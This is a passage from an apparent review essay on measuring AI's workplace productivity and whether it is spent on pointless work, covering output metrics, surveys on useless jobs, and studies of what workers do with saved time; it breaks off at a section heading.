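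A higher output count can also mean more work for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that tracks engineering teams. Individual developers were still producing more in May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output.

Automatic tests do not fully solve this. In work listed in METR's *Notes*, researchers examined AI agents' code changes that had passed a benchmark's tests and found that the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half.

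Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out how much a count of code can reveal. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Eight times the code is not eight times the research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa assumed that coding used to take half of their time and that AI had not sped up the other half. In a standard economic model,

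research output = (code)^½ × (other work)^½

Multiplying the code by eight therefore multiplies research output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa also varied how easily code can substitute for other work, and the result stayed within about 3% of 2.8 across a wide range of assumptions.

The weaker assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as before. Developers in METR's first trial wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, its real increase is about 4.4 times, and the square root of that is 2.1.

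Kwa also considered barely useful code, such as a diagram of all of a project's tasks that nobody would have drawn by hand, and the chance that researchers write more code because it has become fun. Kwa's best guess was still a gain of about 2.5 times, though some colleagues at METR disagreed. Like the model of old and new tasks, the calculation assumes that people spend their time where it is most valuable, which anyone who thinks offices are full of pointless work would reject.

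### Outcomes that someone values

Counting problems solved for customers, or purchases they chose to make, avoids much of this. These outcomes reflect the quality of the work as well as the amount, because a customer who gets a wrong answer comes back or goes elsewhere. They also include useful work that nobody did before, such as the chatbot's answers to shoppers whose questions used to go unanswered.

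The researcher still has to track the outcome long enough to see whether the work succeeded. Suppose AI raises the number of issues a support agent closes from ten a day to twelve, but customers returning with the same problem rise from one a day to three. She closes 20% more issues but still solves only nine a day. A target for closed issues makes this worse, because it gives her a reason to close them before they are solved.

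Outcome measures work badly for jobs far from customers. Payroll, staff training and legal checks affect customers only indirectly, often after months, and it is hard to trace a sale back to a training course. For an internal report, the closest equivalent to a customer outcome is a decision that somebody would have made differently without the report. Even a real outcome can come at someone else's expense, as when a seller uses AI to win a payment dispute against an honest customer.

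So this kind of measure can identify pointless work where there is a customer to ask, but the office jobs Graeber had in mind often have no customer.

### Revenue per worker

Revenue per worker covers everything a firm's customers pay for, including gains from reorganising a department, which no study of single tasks would find. Unread internal reports do not raise it, so it can help identify work that is useless to the employer, but not work that is useless to society and still brings in revenue, such as reports that clients buy only because a rule requires them.

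Revenue per worker is also easy to misread. A firm with 100 staff and $20 million in sales has revenue of $200,000 per worker. If it outsources the work of 20 people, the figure rises to $250,000, although nobody has become more productive. Value added per worker avoids this problem. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut costs and competition lowers prices, customers gain, but revenue per worker may not rise.

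The larger problem is finding a fair comparison, because firms choose whether to adopt AI. The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters over the same period. Here are four invented figures for revenue per worker.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that adopted AI | $200,000 | $230,000 | +$30,000 |
| Firms that did not | $180,000 | $198,000 | +$18,000 |

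After adoption, the adopters are $32,000 ahead of the other firms, but they were already $20,000 ahead before. The adopters gained $30,000 over the period, while the other firms gained $18,000. Subtracting the second gain from the first leaves $12,000 as the estimated effect of AI.

That holds only if the adopters would have grown by the same $18,000 without AI. If they would instead have grown by the same 10%, they would have reached $220,000 and the effect is $10,000. Researchers usually check whether the two groups grew similarly in earlier years. This can reveal that adopters have always grown faster, but not that a firm bought AI because it had just won a big contract.

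The method can also count a transfer as a gain. If each adopter takes $5,000 of sales per worker from a non-adopter of the same size, the estimated effect is $10,000 per worker, because one group's sales rise by $5,000 and the other's fall by the same amount. Total sales have not changed. This is a serious weakness when studying AI in sales, recruitment or bidding, where firms compete for the same customers or contracts.

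Noise is the other difficulty. As a rule of thumb, a study needs about 16 × (spread ÷ effect)² members in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect. If people's times on a writing task vary by about 50% and AI cuts them by 40%, 25 people in each group are enough. But if growth in revenue per worker varies by 20 percentage points across firms and AI adds 1.4%, a study needs about 3,300 firms in each group. That 1.4% is what the average time saving across Korea's workforce would add if all of it became sales. With a few hundred firms, a finding of no effect is therefore weak evidence that AI has none. Executives' own estimates are not a reliable substitute, because the finance chiefs surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues believed in bigger gains than their revenue implied.

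### Wages, hours and national productivity

Payroll and tax records cover whole populations and do not depend on anyone's memory. Economists have used Danish registers of this kind to study chatbots. These records can show whether workers get any of the gain as higher pay or a shorter week, but they leave out any gain that employers keep as profit or that workers take as rest at their desks.

Wages also change slowly. If AI raises pay across a whole occupation, comparing users with non-users in that occupation will not show the increase. Wage records are little help in identifying pointless work, because people in pointless jobs are paid too.

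National productivity includes every sale in the economy, so gains that one firm makes at another's expense cancel out. Its main weakness as a measure of AI's effect is that there is no identical country without AI to compare with. US productivity growth has shifted by more than a percentage point a year between periods for reasons unrelated to generative AI, so an effect of half a point a year could stay hidden for a long time.

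Forecasters therefore often build their estimates from individual tasks, using Hulten's theorem. For small changes, a productivity gain in one activity raises total output by the gain multiplied by the activity's share of GDP. If AI cuts the cost of tasks that make up 4% of GDP by 15%, output rises by 0.04 × 0.15, or 0.6%. Acemoglu used this kind of calculation to forecast a gain of about half a percent over ten years. The shares are based on what people paid for the tasks, so pointless work counts as much as useful work that was paid the same.

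### Trials that could detect pointless work

Nearly all these methods compare doing a task with AI to doing it without AI, so they don't measure whether the task is worth doing. To find out whether the analyst's report matters, someone has to stop writing it and see what changes.

A company could use a randomised trial to measure the value of its internal reports and of writing them with AI. If it produces 300 regular reports, it could randomly choose 100 for staff to write without AI, 100 to write with AI and 100 to drop, and keep this up for three months. Nobody would tell readers which reports were missing on purpose. Researchers would then track outcomes that matter to people outside the process, such as late orders, budget errors, customer complaints and the hours readers spend looking for the same information elsewhere.

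If people who receive reports written without AI do no better than people who stop receiving reports, most of the reports were probably pointless. The group with AI shows how much of the time wasted on them the tool alone would have saved.

Complaints alone would be a poor guide to which reports are useful. A manager may complain about losing an unused report because it made her team look important, while a reader may make a worse decision without a useful report and never realize it. Two reports with the same figures also cause a problem, because dropping either does no harm but dropping both might. The company could deal with this by dropping all the reports on one subject in randomly chosen departments, but it would then have fewer units to compare.

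Some useful tasks look pointless in any short test. If a safety record matters once in 20 years, the chance that anybody needs it in a given three months is just over 1%. Even if a company drops 100 reports and nothing goes wrong, up to about 3% of such reports could still matter. For accident logs, legal records and backups, a company has to consider how much damage a rare failure would do, which a removal test does not measure.

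METR asked its survey respondents how much pay they would give up to keep AI at work for a month, and the median answer was 29% of salary. METR gave this little weight, partly because employers get most of the value of what their staff produce. It suggested also asking employers, and actually taking AI away from some respondents for a month. Employers' answers would show what AI is worth to the company, but they would still include the value of any reports the company wrongly believes it needs.

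Many offices run a rough version of the removal test by accident when someone goes on leave and nobody covers her work. If nobody has asked for her weekly report by the time she returns, that is some evidence that it isn't needed. But people tend to take holidays in quiet weeks and finish urgent work before they go, which makes their tasks look less necessary than they are. An unexpected illness is a better test because people don't choose when it happens.

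## How much paid work is pointless, and whether AI is used on it

Nobody has stopped a random sample of a country's work to see whether anyone would miss it, so estimates of how much work is pointless, including Graeber's, come from asking the people who do it. Their answers can be used to check the claims that much paid work is pointless and that people use AI mainly on that work.

### What the surveys asked

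The figure people quote most often in support of Graeber comes from a 2015 YouGov poll prompted by his essay. YouGov asked British workers whether their job was making a meaningful contribution to the world, and 37% said it was not, 50% said it was, and 13% were unsure. The sample was just over 900 people, according to Workplace Insight, but a larger survey gave a similar result. YouGov's *Overall, one third of Britons say their job...* (2024) repeats the question with 5,889 workers and reports 33%.

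The phrase "to the world" is a problem because a hairdresser may be sure that her customers value her work and still hesitate to claim that much. Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2022), three sociologists who tested Graeber's claims, argue in *Alienation Is Not ‘Bullshit’* that this wording sets the bar too high for a theory about completely pointless jobs. YouGov found fewer doubters when it asked British workers simply how meaningful their job was. Of those workers, 26% thought their job lacked meaning, and only 9% called it "not meaningful at all".

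A milder question gives a much lower figure. Dur and van Lent's *Socially Useless Jobs* uses an international survey that asks people how far they agree with the statement "My job is useful to society". Among more than 27,000 workers in 37 countries in 2015, 8% disagreed, about 75% agreed and 17% did neither. In Britain 10% disagreed, in the same year that YouGov got 37%. Both surveys covered British workers in the same year, so most of the gap must come from the questions and the answers on offer. In the international survey, workers with doubts could say they neither agreed nor disagreed, which is easier than saying no.

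Soffia and colleagues used a 2015 European survey in which interviewers visited people at home and asked how often they felt they did useful work, from "always" to "never". Of nearly 30,000 employees in the European Union, 4.8% said rarely or never. That figure probably underestimates the share of pointless jobs because Soffia and colleagues counted "sometimes" as useful. Someone who feels useful one day a week would not be counted as having a useless job. The question also doesn't specify who benefits. The researchers think "useful" matches Graeber's standard, but a lobbyist could feel very useful to his employer and privately doubt that anyone else gains.

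Walo (2023), *‘Bullshit’ After All?*, used a US survey that asked workers whether their jobs made a positive impact on community and society. About one in five of the more than 1,800 workers considered their jobs socially useless, according to HealthDay's *About 1 worker in 5 feels their job makes no difference*. That is close to the 24% of 480 Americans who told YouGov that their jobs made no meaningful contribution to the world, according to Splinter's *Nearly a quarter of all Americans say their jobs are meaningless*.

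| Source | Workers | What they judged | Share with a useless or meaningless job |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2015 | Just over 900 in Britain | Meaningful contribution to the world | 37% |
| YouGov, 2024 | 5,889 in Britain | The same | 33% |
| Splinter | 480 in the US | The same | 24% |
| Walo | Over 1,800 in the US | Useful work and a positive impact on society | About 20% |
| Dur and van Lent | Over 27,000 in 37 countries | Usefulness to society | 8%, plus 17% undecided |
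| Soffia and colleagues | Nearly 30,000 in the EU | How often they feel they do useful work | 4.8% |

The argument about productivity depends on whether anyone outside the organisation would miss the work, and "useful to society" is the wording closest to that. On that wording, about one worker in twelve considers their own job useless. The share rises to a quarter if all the undecided workers are assumed to think so too. Either share is a lot of people, but far below the half that Graeber believed in.

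He also thought that useless jobs were multiplying quickly, but none of the surveys shows this. Soffia and colleagues found that the European share fell from about 7% in 2005 to 5.5% in 2010 and 4.8% in 2015. Dur and van Lent's corrected figures are 12% for 1989, 10% for both 1997 and 2005, and 8% for 2015. They saw no clear trend in these figures because different countries took part each time, but there is certainly no rapid rise.

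### Which of Graeber's occupations feel useless

Graeber expected useless jobs to be concentrated in finance, law, marketing, administration and management, and rare among cleaners, refuse collectors and others who do plainly necessary work for low pay. The raw European figures mostly show the opposite.

| Occupation (EU, 2015) | Rarely or never feel their work is useful |
|---|---|
| Health associate professionals, including nurses | 1.3% |
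| Legal, social and cultural professionals | 1.3% |
| Teachers | 1.7% |
| Business and administration professionals | 1.9% |
| Sales workers | 7.7% |
| Cleaners and helpers | 8.1% |
| Refuse workers and similar | 9.7% |
| Labourers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport | 15.2% |

Graeber was right that nurses and teachers tend to feel useful, and partly right about sales staff. But lawyers and administrators felt about as useful as teachers did, and no occupation came close to having a majority who felt useless. Soffia and colleagues also tested his idea that student debt pushes graduates into pointless jobs. Among British workers under 30, 7.2% of graduates felt their work was useless, compared with 14.6% of non-graduates. His claim that such jobs make people miserable was better supported. British workers who felt useless scored 49 on a standard index of wellbeing, compared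 with 65 for the rest, although depressed people may also be quicker to think their work is worthless.

Dur and van Lent's results fit Graeber's argument better. The twenty occupations with the highest shares of useless jobs included sales, marketing and public relations professionals, finance managers, and sales and purchasing agents, all above 14%. But they also included assembly workers and manual labourers, at about 14%, and managers were no more likely than anyone else to call their work useless.

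Walo's study explains some of this conflict. He compared workers with equally routine jobs, equal freedom and equally good management. Those in the occupations Graeber had named, except law, were significantly more likely to think their jobs socially useless.

Both patterns can be true. Suppose, for example, that 10% of assembly workers and 10% of marketing staff call their jobs useless. If monotony and bad bosses account for eight of those ten percentage points among assembly workers but only two among marketing staff, adjusting for working conditions leaves 2% of assembly workers and 8% of marketing staff, a fourfold difference. The adjustment is reasonable if a bad boss makes useful work feel pointless, but it would mislead if the monotony were itself a sign that the work was pointless, as it might be for someone who fills in a form every day that nobody reads.

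Soffia and colleagues prefer to explain it by alienation, Karl Marx's term for what happens to people who have no control over their work and no chance to develop their abilities. On this view, a labourer whom nobody listens to may call his job useless even though he is helping to build homes for forty families. Walo found that working conditions mattered too. According to the University of Zurich, he concluded that people's sense of uselessness depends on several things, some of which may have nothing to do with how useful the work is.

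The surveys are also evidence against managerial feudalism as an explanation. If managers' desire for status were the main cause of useless jobs, public bodies should have the most of them, because they face little competition. Dur and van Lent found that public-sector workers were about six percentage points less likely to call their job useless, a big difference when the average is 8%. Many public-sector workers are nurses, teachers and firefighters, and the share among government clerks was close to average, so the comparison doesn't rule out pointless work in government offices. But it gives no evidence that officials feel more useless than people in private companies.

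Catalyst's *Where Did the Bullshit Jobs Go?* (2022) argues that Graeber was wrong to define pointless work by workers' feelings. It accepts that the jobs people feel are useless are mostly low-paid, insecure and manual, and have become rarer, but argues that bureaucracy and employers' obsession with control fill useful jobs with pointless activity. That could be right, but rejecting workers' opinions as evidence means giving up the only measure anyone has applied to whole countries.

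### Pointless tasks inside useful jobs

A survey of jobs, however accurate, would miss pointless tasks within useful jobs, such as an analyst's weekly report that nobody reads. Graeber tried to add such tasks to his total. He used a business survey in which American office workers spent 46% of their time on email, administration, interruptions and wasteful meetings, and counted all of that time as pointless.

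His estimate of total waste depends far more on that 46% than on the share of useless jobs. Suppose only 8% of jobs are useless, as Dur and van Lent found, instead of 37%. If 46% of everyone else's time were wasted, the total would be 8% plus 46% of the remaining 92%, or about half of all work. But Soffia and colleagues object that dealing with email is not the same as doing something pointless. A support agent's email may be the entire service the customer paid for. If 8% of jobs are useless and a tenth of the time in the others is wasted, the total falls to about 17%.

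Nobody seems to have measured that fraction for a whole workforce. The closest study, *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* by Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), looked at individual tasks. They recruited 202 American workers online and had each rate up to ten tasks they knew well. The tasks came from the US Labor Department's database of occupations, and people mostly do them on a computer. The survey produced 620 ratings of 171 tasks in 22 occupations.

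Workers rated each task from 1 to 5 on five statements based on Graeber's theory: the task feels pointless, nothing important would change if they stopped doing it, it does not contribute to the organisation's goals, they would be embarrassed to explain it to an outsider, and they do it only for bureaucracy or appearances. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others. A single underlying score captured about 60% of the variation in the answers, so Ghia and colleagues used it to measure how pointless a task feels.

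The workers also rated how much they would want an AI to do the task for them if it could do it completely. Their wish to hand a task over rose by 0.39 points on the five-point scale (confidence interval 0.30 to 0.48) for each standard deviation increase in how pointless it felt. A task that felt fairly pointless (one standard deviation above average) would therefore score about 0.8 points higher than one that felt fairly worthwhile (one below). The effect is clear, but many workers would still want to keep a task they find pointless or hand over one they find worthwhile.

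Ghia and colleagues also asked how involved the worker would need to be in a task if AI helped with it. The more pointless a task felt, the less involvement people thought it needed, by 0.22 points per standard deviation of perceived pointlessness. For the most pointless tasks, people wanted an AI that was fast, simple and decisive, and cared less about getting explanations from it.

Both results describe workers' opinions. The workers guessed how well an AI would do the tasks, and Ghia and colleagues did not test these guesses. Someone who thinks a task is pointless may also underrate the skill in it. The statistical model held the task and the occupation constant, so the 0.39 mostly reflects differences between people who do the same task. For example, one loan officer might find the paperwork pointless and want to be rid of it, while a colleague takes pride in it. The 0.39 is therefore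 weaker evidence than it first appears that AI will increasingly be used on a fixed set of pointless tasks. The sample also cannot show how common pointless tasks are, because the researchers picked tasks that were plausible targets for AI.

The tasks that scored as most pointless were routine ones, such as processing loan applications and preparing legal documents. Loan processing still matters to a family waiting for a mortgage. Ghia and colleagues say that a task can feel pointless and still have value, since it can matter for compliance or accountability. Their clearest case is a nurse who rated ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests as highly purposeful, but recording patients' medical information and vital signs as less meaningful.

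Her preference is easy to understand, because choosing a test uses her training. Writing down a pulse and a temperature takes minutes of copying, and on most shifts nothing comes of it. But the record lets the night nurse see that a patient's pulse has been climbing since noon. Patients would come to harm if the hospital dropped the task, so it doesn't qualify as pointless. The benefit comes later and goes to someone else, and the nurse who made the record may never hear about it.

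This difference matters for AI. Cancelling the nurse's task would be dangerous, but a device that recorded the numbers accurately would be a clear gain, because it would free her time and the night nurse would still have the chart. A wrong number could hurt a patient, so wanting a fast tool that needs little checking is a poor guide here.

### Whether AI suits the tasks people dislike

A second paper seems to contradict the hope that AI will take over the drudgery. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, apparently used the same survey of 202 workers, then had the AI model GPT-4o imitate workers and rate 10,131 tasks. Tasks exposed to AI, meaning that current or near-future systems could plausibly do them or speed them up a lot, scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom to decide how to do the work than unexposed tasks. The unexposed tasks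 involved more contact with people, such as counselling students.

The finding is less alarming than the paper's title. Ranjit and colleagues treated a gap of a tenth of a point on the five-point scale as large enough to matter. Six of the seven differences they found also appeared when they used only human workers' ratings. The exception was creativity, so the claim that AI especially threatens creative tasks depends on GPT-4o's estimates of workers' ratings. They also measured exposure by comparing tasks with patents, which is a prediction about technology and doesn't measure whether anybody uses it.

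Their list of 33 questions included the same five about pointlessness, and none of those five is among the seven differences. So by this measure, the tasks that AI could take on were not noticeably more or less pointless than the rest. That fits reasonably well with Ghia and colleagues' result that people would like AI to do what feels pointless, but the technology is not especially good at it.

A field experiment at a central bank supports the same conclusion. In *A Task-Based Approach to Generative AI*, Marsal and Perkowski (2025) randomly gave staff at the National Bank of Slovakia access to generative AI for tasks like those in their jobs. Most staff worked faster and better with AI, and it helped more with non-routine work than with routine work. Staff in routine jobs gained more overall, even though AI was less effective on the routine part of their work. A simulation suggested that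 the bank could raise output by 7.3% by reassigning tasks among staff.

Routine tasks can be essential, as payroll is, but they are the ones people tend to find pointless. If the Slovak result holds generally, AI in 2025 helped least with the tasks people most wanted help with. Agents that can fill in and file a form, instead of only drafting text, may have changed that since.

### What people use AI for

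How people use AI matters more here than what it could do, and the best evidence on that is *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of nearly 14,000 American workers between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw the ten tasks rated most important for their occupation in the Labor Department's database, ticked the ones they did, and then ticked those for which they regularly used generative AI. By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI in their jobs.

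| Task | Share of those who do it who use AI for it |
|---|---|
| Reading documents to gather technical information | 61.3% |
| Preparing research reports | 60.7% |
| Analysing data to find trends | 57.5% |
| Developing marketing plans | 55.0% |
| Obtaining formal documentation or authorisation | 45.5% |
| Checking documents for accuracy or compliance | 7.9% |
| Recording service or repair work | 0% |
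| Measuring patients' physical attributes | 0% |

Clerical and compliance jobs mostly rank near the bottom for AI use, which suggests that people don't use AI mainly for box ticking. Bick and colleagues estimated how many people in each occupation would use AI, based on earlier predictions of what it could help with. They expected 54% of receptionists to use it, but only 7.6% did. The expected and actual figures were 61% and 16.8% for medical secretaries, and 56% and 26.7% for data entry clerks. Confidential records, fixed procedures and fear of serious errors probably limit AI use in these jobs. The heaviest users were computer scientists, security analysts and programmers, who have more freedom to choose their tools.

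The record-keeping that the nurse would presumably hand over first resembles the tasks for which hardly anyone reports using AI. The zeros may understate AI use, since Bick and colleagues included tasks with as few as 20 responses, and some workers may not notice AI built into other software. But the gap between what people say they want to delegate and what they do delegate seems real.

Some of these figures could support the pointless-work view. Nearly half of the people who seek formal documents or permissions use AI for it, about five times as many as predicted. Among public relations specialists, an occupation Graeber singled out, 80.4% use AI at work, as do 78.7% of market research and marketing specialists. These are also the kinds of job that came out badly in Dur and van Lent's list. But 87.3% of computer and information research scientists use AI too, and it would be odd to read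 a high rate as a sign of uselessness in marketing but not in research.

A more serious weakness is that the list of tasks doesn't show what each task was for. "Preparing research reports" covers both a study that changes how a hospital treats sepsis and a weekly report that nobody opens. Bick and colleagues also showed people only the ten most important tasks in their occupation, which left out the minor paperwork where pointless work is most likely. A teacher's list would include planning lessons, but perhaps not making a third copy of the attendance data.

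Records of what people type into chatbots do not show whether the work was worth doing. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations in one dataset counted as editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which the database lists that task. Bick and colleagues explain that the software classifying the conversations has the text but usually not the user's job. Editing is a step in producing something larger, such as a legal contract or a grant application, and whether the editing was worth doing depends on that larger work.

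They also found that whether people used AI for a task depended more on the worker than on the task. The task explained about 11% of the variation in AI use. Adding the individual raised that to 44%, and age, sex, race and education accounted for little of the increase. People who had used AI for at least six months applied it to 0.4 more tasks than newer users. It looks as if people learn the tool and then use it across their work, which makes it less likely that they single out their pointless tasks for AI.

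The number of people who use AI for a task doesn't show how much time it saves them. Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) reports on a European Central Bank survey, which suggests that the largest savings, almost eight hours a week, come from writing and correcting code, although only about 8% of workers use AI for that. The more common uses are research, gathering information, writing and editing. So if AI saved time mostly on pointless work, much of that work would have to be code, or the kind of reading and writing that the American workers also describe.

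If a share *p* of all work is pointless, half of AI use falls on it only if people use AI (1 − *p*)/*p* times as readily on pointless work as on the rest. That is more than eleven times as readily if 8% of work is pointless, four times if 20% is, and equally readily if half is. A wish to delegate that rises by 0.39 points on a five-point scale is far weaker than a fourfold preference, and the low use of AI by clerks points in the other direction.

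The claim that people use AI mainly on pointless work looks wrong on present evidence, and the claim that a large part of paid work is pointless holds only in a reduced form. Perhaps one job in twelve is pointless, or one in five on a harsher question, plus an unknown number of tasks in useful jobs. People quite likely still use AI for a fair amount of pointless work, because they use it for a fair amount of everything. To measure how much, a survey would have to combine Ghia and colleagues' statement about stopping the task with Bick and colleagues' question about using AI for it, and include minor paperwork. Even then, some workers would probably misjudge whether their tasks are pointless.

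## What workers do with the time they save

The argument that AI creates little value because it speeds up pointless work depends on workers filling the time they save with more pointless work. Three research teams have studied how workers use that time. One asked Danish workers directly, another compared Korean workers' hours with their output, and a third logged what office staff did in their software. Their findings differ, but none found much evidence that new pointless work takes up the saved time.

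### Other tasks

In late 2024 Statistics Denmark surveyed workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including software development, marketing, accounting, teaching and clerical work. It invited 115,000 people, and about 25,000 at 7,000 workplaces completed the survey. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked their answers to the Danish tax authorities' monthly records of pay and hours.

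About 60% of the workers had used a chatbot at work, and three-quarters of those users said it saved them time. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated the time saved from how often each person used a chatbot and how many minutes it saved them on those days. Someone who saved 15 to 60 minutes on one day a week, for example, counted as saving the midpoint, 37.5 minutes, or 1.6% of a 40-hour week. The average user saved 3%, a little over an hour a week. Marketing professionals saved 6.1% and teachers 0.7%.

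People who had saved time then said what they did with it, and could give more than one answer.

| Use of the saved time | All 11 occupations | Software developers | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other job tasks | 85% | 84% | 85% |
| More of the same task | 29% | 37% | 15% |
| Breaks | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| Leisure | 6% | 8% | 4% |

Most Danish users, like the analyst, appear to turn to other useful work, but the percentages count people rather than hours. A clerk who spent ten of her saved minutes on filing and fifty on her phone could truthfully tick only "other job tasks". Some people may also be reluctant to report using their phones in a government survey about their work.

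The survey also did not cover whether the other tasks were worth doing. If people spread the saved time over their existing tasks much as they spread the rest of their week, about the same share of it would be useful. Going by workers' own opinions of their jobs, that share is most of it. The extra hour is probably worth less than an average one, because people tend to do the most important things first. Even so, only a very pessimistic view of office work would imply no gain at all.

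Saved time is most likely to be useful where somebody is already waiting for the work. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* gives the example of radiologists, who have more than 500 approved AI products, yet some American hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month. A radiologist who saves half an hour can read the next scan in the queue. The analyst has no queue, so what she does next depends largely on what her manager thinks to ask for.

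### Tasks that AI created

AI brings some new tasks, as we would expect if organisations invent work to fill any slack. At Danish workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 8% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of them. The share was about 17% where the employer encouraged chatbot use, provided its own chatbot or trained staff to use one.

Humlum and Vestergaard asked people to describe the new tasks and sorted the ones that involved AI into types.

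| Type of new task | Share | Example | Would anyone miss it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing content, ideas or analysis with AI | 42% | Marketing staff prompting a chatbot for product descriptions | Only if somebody wants the content |
| Checking AI's output and enforcing rules on its use | 35% | Teachers detecting homework that AI wrote | Yes, but the need comes from AI itself |
| Fitting AI into the workplace | 26% | Developers giving a coding assistant examples from their project | Yes, if the tool later pays off |

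Some of the content is probably valuable. At the online retailer that Fang and colleagues studied, AI-written product descriptions raised sales by 2.1%. Fitting AI into the workplace could also be valuable, even though it produces nothing to sell this year, because it is the sort of hidden investment that the productivity J-curve describes.

Checking is harder to classify. A teacher who catches a pupil handing in a chatbot's essay does useful work, but she did not have to do it before chatbots, so the time it takes should be subtracted from the time AI saves. Legal professionals reported writing rules for how their organisation uses AI. This work is useful if it stops someone pasting a client's secrets into a chatbot, but pointless if nobody reads the rules.

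Even if all the checking and rule-writing were pointless, it could not account for much of the saved time. It makes up about a third of the new tasks, and at most about 17% of users have new tasks, so roughly 6% of users do it. Most people who put their saved time into other work spent it on existing tasks. But Humlum and Vestergaard did not measure how many hours the new tasks take, and these tasks could take some people a lot of time.

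About 4% of people who did not use chatbots also reported extra work because of them. Among teachers the figure was 10%, mostly from monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI. Similarly, the analyst's longer report saves her time but takes more of her readers' time.

In a larger survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, more than a quarter of employees said AI had increased workload, pressure and time on mundane tasks (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025, *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*). The Danish equivalent is about 12% of users at workplaces that did not promote chatbots. The international figure combines several complaints, and extra work can be useful. But it suggests that for a sizeable minority, AI has either freed no time or filled the time it freed with dull work.

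### Rest at the desk

Suh and Oh's Korean survey suggests that workers there used the time differently. By mid-2025, 51.8% of Korean workers had used generative AI for their jobs. Those who had used it in the past week cut their working time by 3.8%, close to the Danish figure. However, workers who saved more time did not produce noticeably more.

Suh and Oh inferred whether people were resting at work from several answers, without asking them directly. Respondents reported their total weekly hours and their actual working hours, excluding breaks and idle time, and the difference is on-the-job leisure. They also picked their main tasks from a list for their occupation, estimated how AI had changed the hours each task took, and rated their output on each task against a score of 100 for the time before they used AI. If AI cuts the hours people spend working and their output doesn't rise to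 match, Suh and Oh conclude that people used the saved time to rest.

They think this is a sensible response to how employers set work. If an employer pays a fixed salary and expects one report a week, an analyst who finishes early gains nothing by starting a second report.

The weak link between time saved and output is hard to interpret, because workers who use the time to produce more may report saving none. Suppose AI lets two analysts write a report in two hours instead of five. One writes a single report and rests, so she says she saved three hours, and her output is 100. The other writes two and a half reports in the same five hours, so she says she saved no time, and her output is 250. AI has helped them equally, but the one who reports saving time has the lower output. In a workforce with many of both kinds, time saved and output could be unrelated, or even negatively correlated,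 although many people were producing more.

The better evidence that users rest more is the measured rise in on-the-job leisure, which was 1.3 percentage points of their time at work. That is less than the time they saved. If someone spends 40 hours a week at work and works for 36 of them, a 3.8% cut in working time is nearly 1.4 hours, while 1.3 percentage points of 40 hours is about half an hour. On these figures, users took about two-fifths of the saved time as rest. The remainder may have gone into other tasks, as in Denmark, or into a shorter week.

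The Danish and Korean results are closer than they first appear. The Danish figure is probably too low because workers had to say outright that they spent the time on breaks or leisure. Korean workers only had to estimate hours, but their estimates are rough, and small errors matter when the effect is half an hour a week.

About half of Korean AI users reported little or no change in their working time, and 36% said their output had fallen. Around 40% of those whose output fell said they were not yet used to the tools. Among users who saved time, about 70% of the saving came from a single task, which fits the idea that people use AI on one or two bottlenecks and do the rest of the job much as before.

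### What office software recorded

Both surveys depend on people's memories. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses software logs instead. In its six-month trial of 7,137 office workers at 66 firms, a randomly selected group got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs for email, meetings and documents (not the GitHub Copilot that programmers use). Dillon and Jaffe work at Microsoft, which sells the product, but the random assignment and the logs leave less room for bias than a customer survey would.

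In the table below, the effect of access is the difference between everyone who got the assistant and everyone who did not. The effect of regular use is that difference scaled up to account for low uptake, as in the GitHub Copilot trials.

| Each week | Average before | Effect of access | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours | −3.6 hours |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 hours | −0.3 hours | −0.8 hours |
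| Email conversations answered | 13.6 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Blocks of 30 minutes or more without email | 26.2 hours | +1.4 hours | +4.0 hours |
| Time in online meetings | 5.2 hours | No clear change | No clear change |
| Documents completed | 0.8 | No clear change | No clear change |

In another version of the paper, the estimated saving is two hours a week for people who used the tool in the second half of the trial. On either estimate, they answered about as many emails as before in much less time.

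This is useful evidence on McLuhan's worry that a quicker way to communicate produces more paperwork. If extra messages, meetings and memos had used up the time saved, some of them would have appeared in the logs. Regular users saved 3.6 hours a week on email and, within the margins of error, could have spent up to about 25 more minutes a week in meetings. They could also have produced up to about a fifth more documents, though that estimate covers only the minority of participants who regularly used the word processor. The analyst would have to write two and a half times as many reports to use up the time she saved, so few people in this trial can have been in her position of writing more reports nobody needs.

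It is less clear what they did instead. They might have spent the longer stretches without email on careful analysis or on chatting with colleagues, and the software would record both the same way. Only the drop in evening email clearly meant more rest, and payroll and productivity figures would not capture it because it happened at home.

Dillon and colleagues suspect that meetings and documents did not change because people cannot change them alone. A worker can handle her inbox differently on her own, but shortening a meeting requires everyone in it to agree. Only about 12% of the typical participant's close colleagues also had the assistant. The same obstacle would slow the spread of make-work, since a manager who has not seen how fast the tool writes has little reason to ask for more reports. Six months in which few people had the tool are therefore a fair test of Samo's Law, under which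 pointless work quickly fills any slack. They provide little evidence about the slower version, in which pointless work grows by a few minutes a year.

### Why pay has not moved

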